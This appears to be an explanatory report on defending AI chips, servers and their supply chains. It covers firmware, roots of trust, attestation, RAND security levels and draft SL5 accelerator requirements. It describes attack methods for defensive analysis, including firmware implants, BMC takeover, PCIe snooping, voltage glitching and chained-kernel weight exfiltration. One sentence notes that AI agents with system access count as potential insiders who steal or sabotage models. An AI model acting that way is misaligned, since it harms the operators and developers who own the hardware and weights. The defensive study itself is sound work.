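# Securing AI chips and AI infrastructure supply chains against cyber attack

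## What an AI server is made of and who supplies it

Companies train and run artificial intelligence models in data centres, on servers built around accelerators, which are chips, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, that do the models' arithmetic far faster than an ordinary processor can. Securing this equipment means keeping attackers from stealing, altering or disabling what runs on it. This work begins long before a server reaches the data centre, because many companies design, make, assemble and program the parts, and a flaw or deliberate change introduced at any of them can remain in the finished product. The operator, the organisation that runs the data centre, mostly did not choose what is inside the server and cannot easily see it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the hardware supply chain as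 concentrated and poorly secured, and links this to demand so intense that it has shortened the time between product generations.

### Inside the machine

A server is one computer in a data centre, and a rack is the cabinet that holds a stack of them. In NVIDIA's current flagship, the Vera Rubin NVL72, the whole rack works as a single large accelerator. It holds 18 servers, built as flat drawers called compute trays, and switch trays that connect them. NVIDIA counts 1,296 chips per rack, including 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. That total covers only NVIDIA's own chips and the memory packaged with the GPUs.

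Each compute tray carries four Rubin GPUs. Each GPU has two large pieces of silicon (dies) with a total of 336 billion transistors, and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor, so they can send it data at very high speed. During a run, this memory holds the data the model is working on and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which makes it the most valuable target in the building for a thief.

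In each tray, two host processors, called Vera, run the operating system, load programs and supply the GPUs with data. A separate small computer on the board, the baseboard management controller (BMC), lets staff manage the server remotely. It can switch the machine on and off, change its start-up settings and install new firmware, all without the operating system. It runs on standby power, so it keeps working when the processors and GPUs are off, and it is usually connected to a separate management network.

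Data leaves a GPU by two routes. Within the rack, it travels through switch chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed connection. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists nine trays of these switches per rack. Traffic to other racks passes through network cards and then Ethernet or InfiniBand switches. The GPU's tray also contains a DPU, or data processing unit, which is a network card with its own processors. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, and it runs networking, storage and security functions separately from the host. It can also manage the tray's other network cards over dedicated connections, according to NVIDIA, so an operator can keep control of the network even when a customer controls the host.

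Smaller systems use the same kinds of parts in a more traditional chassis. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes that server as having a motherboard tray, which holds the host processors and BMC, and a GPU tray, which holds the accelerators and their switches.

### The software under the operating system

Nearly every part described above runs firmware, the low-level software stored on a component that starts and controls it beneath the operating system. There is a lot of it. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* includes the inventory of one tray from the previous generation, the GB200, which also has four GPUs and two host processors. The inventory has 33 entries, each with its own version number:

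| Part of the GB200 compute tray | Entries |
|---|---|
| GPUs (main firmware and a small information store for each) | 8 |
| Network cards | 6 |
| Root-of-trust chips, which guard the start-up of other chips | 6 |
| CPLDs, small programmable chips for board-level control | 5 |
| Host processors | 2 |
| BMCs (one for the tray, one for the GPU board) | 2 |
| FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture | 2 |
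| UEFI, the code that starts the host and loads its operating system | 1 |
| Configuration of the internal PCIe switch | 1 |

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counts 18 compute trays in a GB200 rack. That makes 594 entries, not including the switch trays, which have their own BMC, start-up code, root of trust and operating system. Even the power supplies in the DGX B200 take firmware updates.

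The firmware in an AI server comes from more than one company. A test configuration that Cisco published for one of its GPU servers combines Cisco's firmware on the BMC, NVIDIA's on the network card and Micron's on the storage drives. An operator of that server depends on all three companies to engineer their firmware well and keep it updated.

Suppose an operator rents out whole servers as bare metal, with none of its own software between the customer and the hardware. A hostile customer plants code in the motherboard's flash memory, where the UEFI firmware is stored, and returns the server. The operator wipes the drives and installs a clean operating system, and the next customer adds a malware scanner. But the altered firmware runs first at every start and loads the operating system, so it can change that system before the scanner is running. The scanner relies on the altered operating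 system to list files and programs, so it can report that the machine is clean. Guo and Tomlinson name bare-metal rental and a compromised BMC as the two ways such an attack becomes feasible in an AI data centre, and they note that the implant can survive a wiped operating system, a new hard drive and a factory reset.

### How a machine can show what it is running

Defences against this start with cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash serves as the file's fingerprint.

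A digital signature ties that fingerprint to a maker. The maker signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the key's owner and has not changed since it was signed. Buyers often miss a limit of this check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, explains that verification covers nothing that happened before publication. The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, exploited this limit. Attackers inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it, so the signature was valid and customers' computers accepted it.

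The root of trust is the part of a chip that performs the first check when the power comes on. Every later check depends on its keys and first code, and nothing earlier can verify it. Makers put as much of it as they can in circuitry or permanent memory that software cannot alter. It may sit inside the chip it protects or in a separate chip alongside, as in the GB200 tray. The inventory above shows that these separate chips also run updatable firmware, which needs protecting too.

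Attestation reports the result to someone outside the machine. The device signs a statement of its identity and the hashes of the code it started, and the other party compares those hashes with known good hashes, called reference values, before trusting the device. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA supplies the reference values and also runs a service that does the comparison, though customers can work from cached results or fully offline. A customer who uses the service therefore learns that the rack is running the code NVIDIA released, but not whether that code is sound.

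A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps code and data out of reach of the machine's own operating system and administrators. Typically, the hardware encrypts the area's memory and blocks outside access. NVIDIA extends this protection to the whole Vera Rubin rack by also encrypting the connections between processors and GPUs, which it says protects a customer's model even from the cloud company that owns the rack. A customer has no reason to send secrets into an isolated area until attestation has shown that it is genuine.

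### From licensed design to working rack

Accelerator designs usually include parts licensed from other companies. Arm, a British company, licenses processor cores that other firms build into their chips; the DPU in a Vera Rubin tray contains 64 of Arm's Neoverse V2 cores. Synopsys and Cadence license other ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect a chip to its memory. The chip designer receives each licensed part as a file, which it often cannot inspect in full, and copies the contents into every chip it sells.

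An AI chip designer, such as NVIDIA, AMD, Google or Amazon, combines these blocks with its own circuits, using design software that comes mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The software translates an engineer's description of what the chip should do into a physical layout of billions of transistors, too many for anyone to check by eye. The designer then sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called tapeout. Changing the circuitry after that requires new masks, causes months of delay and is expensive.

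The foundry, or chip factory, prints the layout onto silicon wafers. For leading AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, describes that concentration as a strategic risk that early policy measures have done little to resolve. It is also a security problem, because one intrusion can affect many customers at once. Malware entered TSMC in 2018 through an outside supplier.

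In the next step, packaging, a specialist plant joins the processor dies to stacks of HBM on a common base and tests the result. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging itself, and firms such as ASE and Amkor also offer it. Brackett describes packaging as a bottleneck for American efforts to make chips at home, so a chip made in the United States may still have to be sent abroad before it can be used.

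Board and server assembly brings in many more suppliers. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the accelerators on circuit boards with host processors, network cards, power circuits and a BMC, whose chip often comes from ASPEED, a little-known Taiwanese firm. They also load the first firmware. Brackett criticizes policymakers for focusing on GPUs and overlooking less prominent chips, particularly FPGAs, which depend on older manufacturing processes where China has built huge state-backed capacity. These chips matter for security too, because the GB200 inventory lists FPGAs and CPLDs alongside the GPUs, each with its own firmware.

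An integrator then turns servers into a working installation by adding racks, cooling, cabling and management software. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro do this under their own brands, but some large operators buy directly from the assembler instead. The operator, which may be a cloud company such as Microsoft or a specialist such as CoreWeave, connects the machines and either uses them or rents them to customers.

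3DTested, a hardware site, reports that NVIDIA may start shipping compute trays fully assembled, leaving server makers with the rack, power, cooling and management software. If that happens, fewer companies will handle the most sensitive parts, and operators will have fewer alternatives when NVIDIA makes a mistake, though they could still turn to another designer. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) names Amazon's Trainium 3, AMD's Helios and Google's TPU as rival rack-scale systems.

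Suppliers keep sending firmware and reference values to the operator for as long as the machine is in service. Few buyers can trace all of this. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and GCSCC, 2026), a British study by an innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, found that 78% of workshop participants described their organisation's view of its AI supply chain as limited or partial. The number is weak evidence about chips, because only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the accompanying survey, and it asked about data and models as well as hardware. Still, hardware is probably not the part of the supply chain they saw best.

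### What can be lost

Security people sort losses into three kinds, confidentiality, integrity and availability, and AI hardware is exposed to all of them.

Secrecy covers the model's weights, its training data and whatever users type in. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions. Data can also leak through a simple oversight. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of a shared GPU whose memory isn't properly cleared between jobs, so the next customer can read remnants of the last one's data.

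Integrity means that the machine computes what it should. The same draft cites research in which attackers used Rowhammer on a GPU to badly degrade a model's accuracy. Rowhammer is a memory fault in which repeated access to some rows changes bits in neighbouring ones. Integrity is hard to police because some defective chips pass their factory tests and then produce incorrect results with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. An operator therefore cannot tell from a wrong result alone whether the cause is a defect or an attack.

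An attacker who controls the BMCs can disrupt availability by switching the servers off. One failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, and large AI sites already see hardware failures daily and sometimes hourly. How much an operator should spend on preventing these attacks depends on who is likely to attempt them. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5.

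### Security by design

The official statement of the idea is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in April 2023 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. More partners signed the October 2023 revision. Under its definition, manufacturers build products "in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to get into devices, data or connected infrastructure. They first study the likely threats, then include protections in the product's blueprints. This work needs money and attention at every layer of design, and CISA says it cannot be "bolted on" afterwards.

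A related principle, secure by default, means that a product is safe out of the box at no extra charge. AI hardware does not always meet this standard. According to NVIDIA's update instructions for the GB200, DGX compute trays all share the same default management password, so the operator has to change it.

Most of the industry developed under the alternative, in which manufacturers shipped products first and fixed flaws later. Customers installed the fixes at their own expense, then paid security vendors, which sell tools for detecting, preventing or investigating attacks, to address the remaining weaknesses. Those tools are useful, but they cannot make up for security features the hardware lacks. A scanner running on the operating system has the same limits as the one in the bare-metal case, and no product on sale can add a root of trust to a chip that left the factory without one.

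CISA's April 2023 secure-by-design guidance is mainly for software makers, who can at least fix a bad design with an update. It recommends processors with built-in fine-grained memory protection but offers chipmakers little else specific to their work. SecurityWeek judged that a formal secure-by-design process would be harder to apply to hardware than to software, though possible. CISA and its partner agencies concede that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities and may cost more to develop.

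The document is also not binding. In 2025 CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve", and some people who followed the programme told Cybersecurity Dive they were pessimistic about its future. An operator who wants an accelerator to be secure by design has to ask for this before buying, ideally before tapeout.

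## Choosing which attackers and attacks to defend against

Some protections must be built into the chip from the start, so an operator has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out before it buys anything. Stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping a lone criminal. An operator that hasn't decided which attackers to defend against tends to buy whatever protections its vendors offer.

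### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of protection

The usual terms for this decision come from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government, about how someone might steal a model's weights. RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind them. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the category with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting research know-how, keeps the same definitions.

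| Category | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, or skilled groups on a low-priority target | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
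| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus help from a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The categories describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC2 operation when it takes a passing interest in a target and an OC5 operation when it badly wants something. OC4 attacks are fairly routine, and RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 a year.

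RAND makes a weaker claim about its highest security level, SL5, than about its lowest, SL1. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the strongest states. In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The levels are cumulative, and their hardware requirements rise steeply. At SL1 an operator needs modern devices with a root of trust. SL2 adds a review of suppliers' security, and SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the operator. At SL4 the operator audits the source code behind its hardware and runs models in trusted execution environments where these are available. At SL5 it uses only hardware that it develops itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a well-funded attacker will probably have a way through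 some of them that the operator doesn't know about.

RAND's lists of measures cover only the theft of weights. An operator that worries more about sabotage or outages can still use the attacker categories, but it has to work out many of the defences itself. The budgets in those categories date from 2024. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and helps them develop new attacks quickly, so $10,000 probably buys a more dangerous attack now than it did then. An operator that falls between two categories should plan for the higher one.

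### The threats NIST lists

Once an operator has chosen its attackers, it needs a list of what they might do. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft for NIST gives 14 groups of threats and challenges for AI data centres. These are the ones that concern hardware, firmware and suppliers:

- **Hardware supply chain:** attackers, including states, tamper with servers, accelerators or network equipment to install backdoors, steal designs or prepare sabotage.
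- **Software supply chain:** attackers put malicious code into the packages that an AI system depends on.
- **Shared machines:** one customer's data leaks to another, or a customer manipulates power or heat to disrupt its neighbours.
- **Insiders:** employees, contractors or administrators steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models. The draft counts AI agents with access to the system as insiders too.
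- **Silent data corruption:** unnoticed errors from defective chips.
- **BMC attacks:** intruders steal management passwords or exploit insecure remote controls, then move from the BMC to the host.
- **UEFI attacks:** malicious start-up code, as in the bare-metal rental example.
- **Accelerator flaws:** weaknesses in GPU hardware, firmware or drivers.

The draft calls firmware threats among the most significant but does not otherwise rank the threats it lists. It leaves detailed treatment of the supply chain and personnel to a companion project, so it names hardware tampering but gives operators little advice on how much to spend defending against it.

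### Sorting the attacks by evidence

Some of these attacks have happened many times, and others may never have happened at all.

Supplier attacks have the longest public record. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to a public software library, using the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a framework that many AI developers use. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, explain that the installer preferred the public copy, which collected usernames and files from developers' machines and sent them out. RAND gives an example in which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought an entire equipment maker, the Swiss cipher machine manufacturer Crypto AG, and used it to read other countries' secrets for decades. RAND also cites a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential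 material to China, and thieves who overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers. Firmware implants also belong in this group, since the security company ESET found one, LoJax, on a victim's computer in 2018.

Other attacks have worked for researchers but have no well-documented criminal or military use against AI hardware. Smith and Ingram describe the Hermes attack, in which someone with physical access to a GPU reconstructs an entire model by recording the unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the standard link between a host processor and its accelerators. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in GPU memory. Another team extracted a computer's encryption keys from outside the room by measuring its electrical emissions, using equipment that cost about $3,000. Researchers have also demonstrated Rowhammer on GPUs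 and built experimental hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry. In Smith and Ingram's survey, every hardware attack comes from academic research, while the real incidents involve software and model files.

The evidence for a few threats is only expert judgement. Guo and Tomlinson say that customers might attack each other through power or heat, but cite no case. Nobody has publicly reported finding a hardware trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. Many experts doubt that a thief could extract a large model's full weights through leaked emissions, because the signal carries so little data, but RAND notes that stealing a key this way might be enough.

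An operator should pay first for defences against attacks that have already had real victims. Many of these defences are cheap, such as checking where software packages come from and limiting who can reach the BMCs. For attacks that only researchers have carried out, the operator should consider what the attacker would need. The Hermes attack requires physical access, so locks and guards already help, and the operator can ask for encrypted links when it next buys hardware. It should pay for defences against hypothetical attacks only if they also stop a better-documented attack, or if it has chosen to resist OC4 or OC5 attackers.

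This rule is less reliable for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The absence of public reports of an attack is therefore decent evidence that criminals, who attack often and leave many victims, aren't using it, but weak evidence that states aren't.

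Expert opinion fills part of this gap. Twenty specialists at a 2025 workshop for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged software supply chain attacks feasible even for amateurs. They thought hardware supply chain attacks were much harder for OC1 and OC2, because these require physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long-running operation. This reasoning seems sound, but the ratings deserve modest weight because only three participants were experts in hardware security and one in supply chain attacks.

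### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on motherboards sold by the server maker Supermicro. The story is still the best-known claim of a hardware implant, and because the evidence for it is weak, it is a good test of how to treat such claims.

Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources, according to Fox Business' *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers*. The sources said Chinese operatives had bribed or bluffed officials at subcontractors' factories into changing the board designs. The chips were supposedly about the size of a grain of rice. Fortune (2018) reported that officials told Bloomberg the chips could modify a server's operating system and let spies control it remotely. Amazon allegedly found them in 2015 while examining Elemental, a company it was about to buy, and Apple allegedly found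 them the same year.

Amazon, Apple, Supermicro and the Chinese government all denied the story. AIwire (2018) reported that Amazon's denial was unusually specific: the company said it had not known about malicious chips when it acquired Elemental and had not worked with the FBI on any such investigation. Apple told the US Congress that the story was "simply wrong", according to SecurityWeek. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also disputed it. Bloomberg replied that six current and former senior national security officials contradicted the companies. Apple and Amazon had commercial reasons to deny a breach, but Apple would have taken a serious legal risk by making a false statement to Congress.

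Supermicro then hired Nardello & Co., an investigations firm. MacRumors (2018) reported that the firm tested boards in current production and versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and examined software and design files. The firm found no malicious hardware. This is useful evidence, but Supermicro paid for the work, the investigators tested only samples, and they could not examine an allegedly altered board because Bloomberg never produced one.

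In Schneier (2018), *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared, and that spies have easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. Bloomberg published a second investigation in February 2021. Hackett (2021) responded with the headline *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* and DatacenterDynamics with "Show us the chips", but nobody has publicly produced one since.

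The allegation is therefore unproven, and Bloomberg's original version is probably wrong. But hardware implants do exist. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit and added implants to it. RAND's list of real-world supply chain attacks includes Chinese attacks on server hardware, qualified only by the word "allegedly", which readers can easily drop when copying the list into a risk assessment.

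Blocking unexpected outgoing connections from servers and BMCs is worthwhile whichever side of the dispute is right. It would hamper the alleged chips, which had to contact their controllers over the network, and it would equally hamper altered firmware or a package like torchtriton. X-raying every motherboard is much harder to justify, because it is worthwhile only if physical implants are fairly likely.

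### Two operators rank the same threats

Suppose one company rents accelerators to small firms, often as whole servers. Another trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, on machines that no outside customer uses. Both companies score six threats from 1 to 5 for likelihood, damage and cost of defence. They multiply likelihood by damage and divide by cost, so a high result means a defence removes a lot of risk for the money. The scores below are invented. To keep the comparison simple, both companies have the same cost scores.

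| Threat | Cost | Rental company: likelihood × damage | Priority | Frontier developer: likelihood × damage | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious firmware on a server | 2 | 4 × 5 | 10 | 3 × 5 | 7.5 |
| Data leaking between customers | 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 | 1 × 2 | 1 |
| Tampered software package | 2 | 4 × 3 | 6 | 4 × 5 | 10 |
| Insider copying data or weights | 3 | 2 × 3 | 2 | 4 × 5 | 6.7 |
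| Implant added at the factory | 5 | 1 × 3 | 0.6 | 2 × 5 | 2 |
| Someone tapping the links between chips | 4 | 1 × 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 5 | 2.5 |

The rental company gives strangers full control of its servers every week, so it secures firmware first and then works on separating its customers. The frontier developer gives priority to software packages, firmware and its own staff, because an attacker could use any of them to reach model weights that may have cost billions of dollars to produce. It puts leaks between customers last because it has no customers on these machines.

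If the developer's security chief believes Bloomberg and raises the likelihood of a factory implant from 2 to 4, the implant's priority also rises from 2 to 4. This moves it above link tapping but still well below insiders, and the company's first three purchases stay the same.

Each company can use the scores to decide which attacks to address first, but how many it must eventually address depends on the attacker it chooses to defend against. RAND notes that different kinds of attack are often independent routes to the weights, so extra spending on defending one route does not make up for a gap in another. If the frontier developer wants to resist OC4, it eventually has to close every route an OC4 attacker could use, including those near the bottom of its list. The rental company might aim for SL2 and not defend against factory implants, since few OC2 attackers could manage one. It should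 still defend against insiders, whom RAND leaves out of SL2 but calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

These rankings can quickly go out of date. If the rental company signs up a customer with a very valuable model, the damage scores rise and more capable attackers take an interest. The company should redo the table before it signs such a contract.

### State attackers and ordinary purchases

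Experts disagree about how much SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, should influence what operators buy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from AI companies. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It makes the main argument for acting early, which is that chipmakers need years to develop security features and that buyers have no influence over a design once it is settled.

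In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, argues that companies will not buy enough of this protection on their own. Backdoors that a foreign state plants for use in a future war do not hurt a company's profits in peacetime, and a company risks falling behind if it spends heavily on security and its rivals do not. Nevo wants the US government to help develop the tools now and decide later whether to deploy them all. Full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

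At the workshop for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether expensive physical measures such as shielded facilities were worth the money. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these measures essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attackers it has dealt with.

The experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report disagreed even more. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Either view is a reason not to invest in SL5, because it would be unnecessary or would fail. The case for SL5 depends on a middle view, that strong defences force even a leading state to spend more, take longer and risk discovery. This view seems the most likely to be right, but there is little public evidence to test it.

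The two camps disagree less about ordinary purchases. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and RAND advises organisations to finish one security level before investing in the next, starting early only on measures that take years. A small rental company that has not secured its BMCs gains almost nothing from shielded rooms. Chip features are different because a designer pays to develop them once and can then include them in every chip it sells. A frontier developer that expects to face OC4 attackers in 2029 should be negotiating those features with chipmakers now, while the rental company can reasonably wait until they are standard.

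## Specifying security features before the chip is designed

Buyers who want security features built into a chip have to ask for them well before tapeout, while engineers are still settling the architecture. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that a major architectural change at NVIDIA takes about three years from design to rollout, though NVIDIA does not publish its timelines. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that getting a new feature into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips without it would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

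That second wait matters mostly to governments that want a feature in every frontier accelerator. An operator securing its own site only has to wait for its own next purchase, but even that leaves little time. On a three-year cycle, a company that approached a chipmaker in March 2026, when the SL5 draft came out, would get its chips in early 2029, and a one-year delay would miss the draft's target date. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

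Not every security feature has to be built into the chip. A chipmaker can change firmware after delivery, and another company can attach a separate security device to a finished accelerator. Petrie and Aarne point out that new firmware relies on whatever hardware protection the chip already has, and that an attacker can more easily detach a device added later. The early request should therefore concentrate on what only circuitry can provide, such as storage for secrets, start-up code that nobody can change, barriers around memory, and encryption engines fast enough for the links. Rules about which programs may run can come later, provided the chip has some way to enforce them.

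### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

The draft's aim is an accelerator that protects a model even when an attacker controls the host processor. The accelerator receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results so that the host cannot read them. Six features make this possible.

The accelerator needs a root of trust with its own identity, meaning a secret key that the factory embeds in the chip and the host cannot read. Without this key, an attacker could substitute another device, or software imitating an accelerator, and receive the weights. Commercial chips already partly meet this need. Rajwade (2026), a Google Cloud architect, writes in the opinion piece *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* that NVIDIA's H100 has a unique identity burned into the silicon, while Google's TPU v5p relies on Titan, a separate chip that is the root of trust for the whole server. A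 separate chip is easier to attack physically, because someone with access to the board can tamper with the signals to and from it.

Attestation uses that identity to detect altered firmware on a genuine device. The draft also calls for accelerators to authenticate each other directly before they exchange data, so that a compromised host cannot pass off an impostor as genuine. It identifies no gap in the attestation of Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation before Vera Rubin, and attestation is probably the feature buyers need to negotiate least.

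Memory isolation stops an attacker who has taken over the host from reading the weights out of the accelerator's memory. Servers normally allow such reads, through direct memory access, to speed up data transfer. The draft requires the accelerator to block the host's access before decrypting anything and to finish encrypting its results before restoring access, with no way for the host to override this. In Blackwell, according to Thiergart and colleagues, isolation depends on a trusted execution environment in the host processor, so a flaw there could expose the GPU's memory too. Rajwade describes the H100 as its own security domain, with a hardware firewall against the host. The two accounts are compatible, since a barrier inside the GPU can still depend on protected host software to set it up. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not rely on the host processor for isolation, which suggests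 that the requirement is technically feasible.

Encrypting the links between chips protects data from an attacker who taps them, as in the Hermes attack on PCIe traffic. The draft calls for hardware encryption on every chip-to-chip connection. Rajwade reports that the H100 encrypts its PCIe traffic and that Google encrypts data moving between TPUs. NVIDIA says it has extended encryption to the GPU links inside a Vera Rubin rack. A buyer should still ask whether the encryption is on by default and how it affects training speed.

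To refuse unauthorised code, the accelerator must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host, because firmware implements the other protections. It must also check the signature on every program it runs, or an attacker could load one that copies the model weights out. Code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the host processor.

Signatures only partly solve this problem. Suppose one approved program copies a block of memory into a buffer and another sends the contents of a buffer out as results. Each is harmless in normal use, but a hostile host could run them in an order that sends out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent it. Firmware could enforce an approved order of tasks, as in Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the operator could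 merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This does not require the chipmaker's help, but it is more work. Nobody has yet shown that either method is practical for everyday training and research.

Tamper protection defends against attackers with physical access to the chip. In the most common physical attack on start-up checks, according to Petrie and Aarne, the attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's supply voltage as it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the firmware. Data must also be unencrypted while the chip computes with it, so the draft extends protection to the compute cores and memory as well as the root of trust. A chip that detects tampering might erase its keys. Commercial products are furthest from the draft on this feature because their makers exclude physical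 attacks from the threats they promise to resist. An attacker who alters the chip at the factory could bypass all six features, and only protecting the manufacturing process addresses that.

Operators who do not need SL5 can point suppliers to less demanding specifications. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes one from the European standards body ETSI that includes isolation between users who share an accelerator.

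### Inside one root of trust

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip designers can build into their own products. Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry consortium, publishes the design and its code. The *Caliptra* specification deliberately limits its scope. Caliptra gives a chip an identity, records what code the chip starts and signs attestations, but it does not isolate the accelerator's memory or encrypt the accelerator's links.

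The boot-code volume of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation sets out what happens when the power comes on. Somewhat simplified, the sequence from factory to running chip is this:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns a random 512-bit secret into fuses, which are tiny elements that it can set only once. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form. At each full restart, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles it into a key store that software cannot read, then clears the registers it used.
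2. The first code runs from read-only memory, which is part of the chip's physical pattern. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a document on the identity scheme that Caliptra uses, counts such code as hardware because nobody can change it after manufacture. The code derives the chip's identity key from the secret and erases the unscrambled secret. The manufacturer has already signed a certificate for the matching public key, so outsiders can recognise the chip.
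3. The code mixes in random values that the owner can burn into the chip at its own site, and derives a second identity key from the result. Someone who stole the factory secret before delivery cannot work out this key.
4. The code loads the first piece of changeable firmware and checks two signatures, one from the chipmaker and one from the owner. It also compares the firmware's security version with a counter in the fuses, to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version with known holes.
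5. The code hashes that firmware and adds the hash to a measurement register, together with facts such as whether anyone has unlocked the chip for debugging. It then derives a new key from the register, signs a certificate for it with the owner-stage key, erases that private key and starts the firmware.
6. That firmware measures the main Caliptra firmware and derives a key for it in the same way. Elsewhere on the chip, each stage deposits the next stage's measurement in Caliptra before starting it.

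The derivation in step 5 has the form

new secret = KDF(previous secret, label, measurement)

where KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation whose result gives away nothing useful about its inputs. If the measurement changes, so does the secret, and so do the keys the chip derives from it. Altered firmware therefore cannot obtain the keys of the genuine version, even if an attacker has somehow got it past the signature check. It cannot go back and issue itself a better certificate either, because the earlier code has erased the key it would need.

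The owner's values in step 3 only help if the operator handles the first delivery carefully. At that point, the operator can judge the chip only by its factory identity, which an attacker with the stolen secret can imitate. The CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone when they register a new chip.

### How one changed image changes the result

Caliptra combines measurements by a process called extension:

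new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)

The real hash function, SHA-384, produces values of 96 hexadecimal digits. This example instead uses a toy rule simple enough to check by hand. It multiplies the old value by 37, adds the new measurement and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a chip starts three firmware images, and an attacker has altered the second.

| Image | Genuine chip: measurement | Register | Altered chip: measurement | Register |
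|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | | 0 | | 0 |
| First changeable firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Main Caliptra firmware | 958 | 202 | 313 | 557 |
| Accelerator firmware | 207 | 681 | 207 | 816 |

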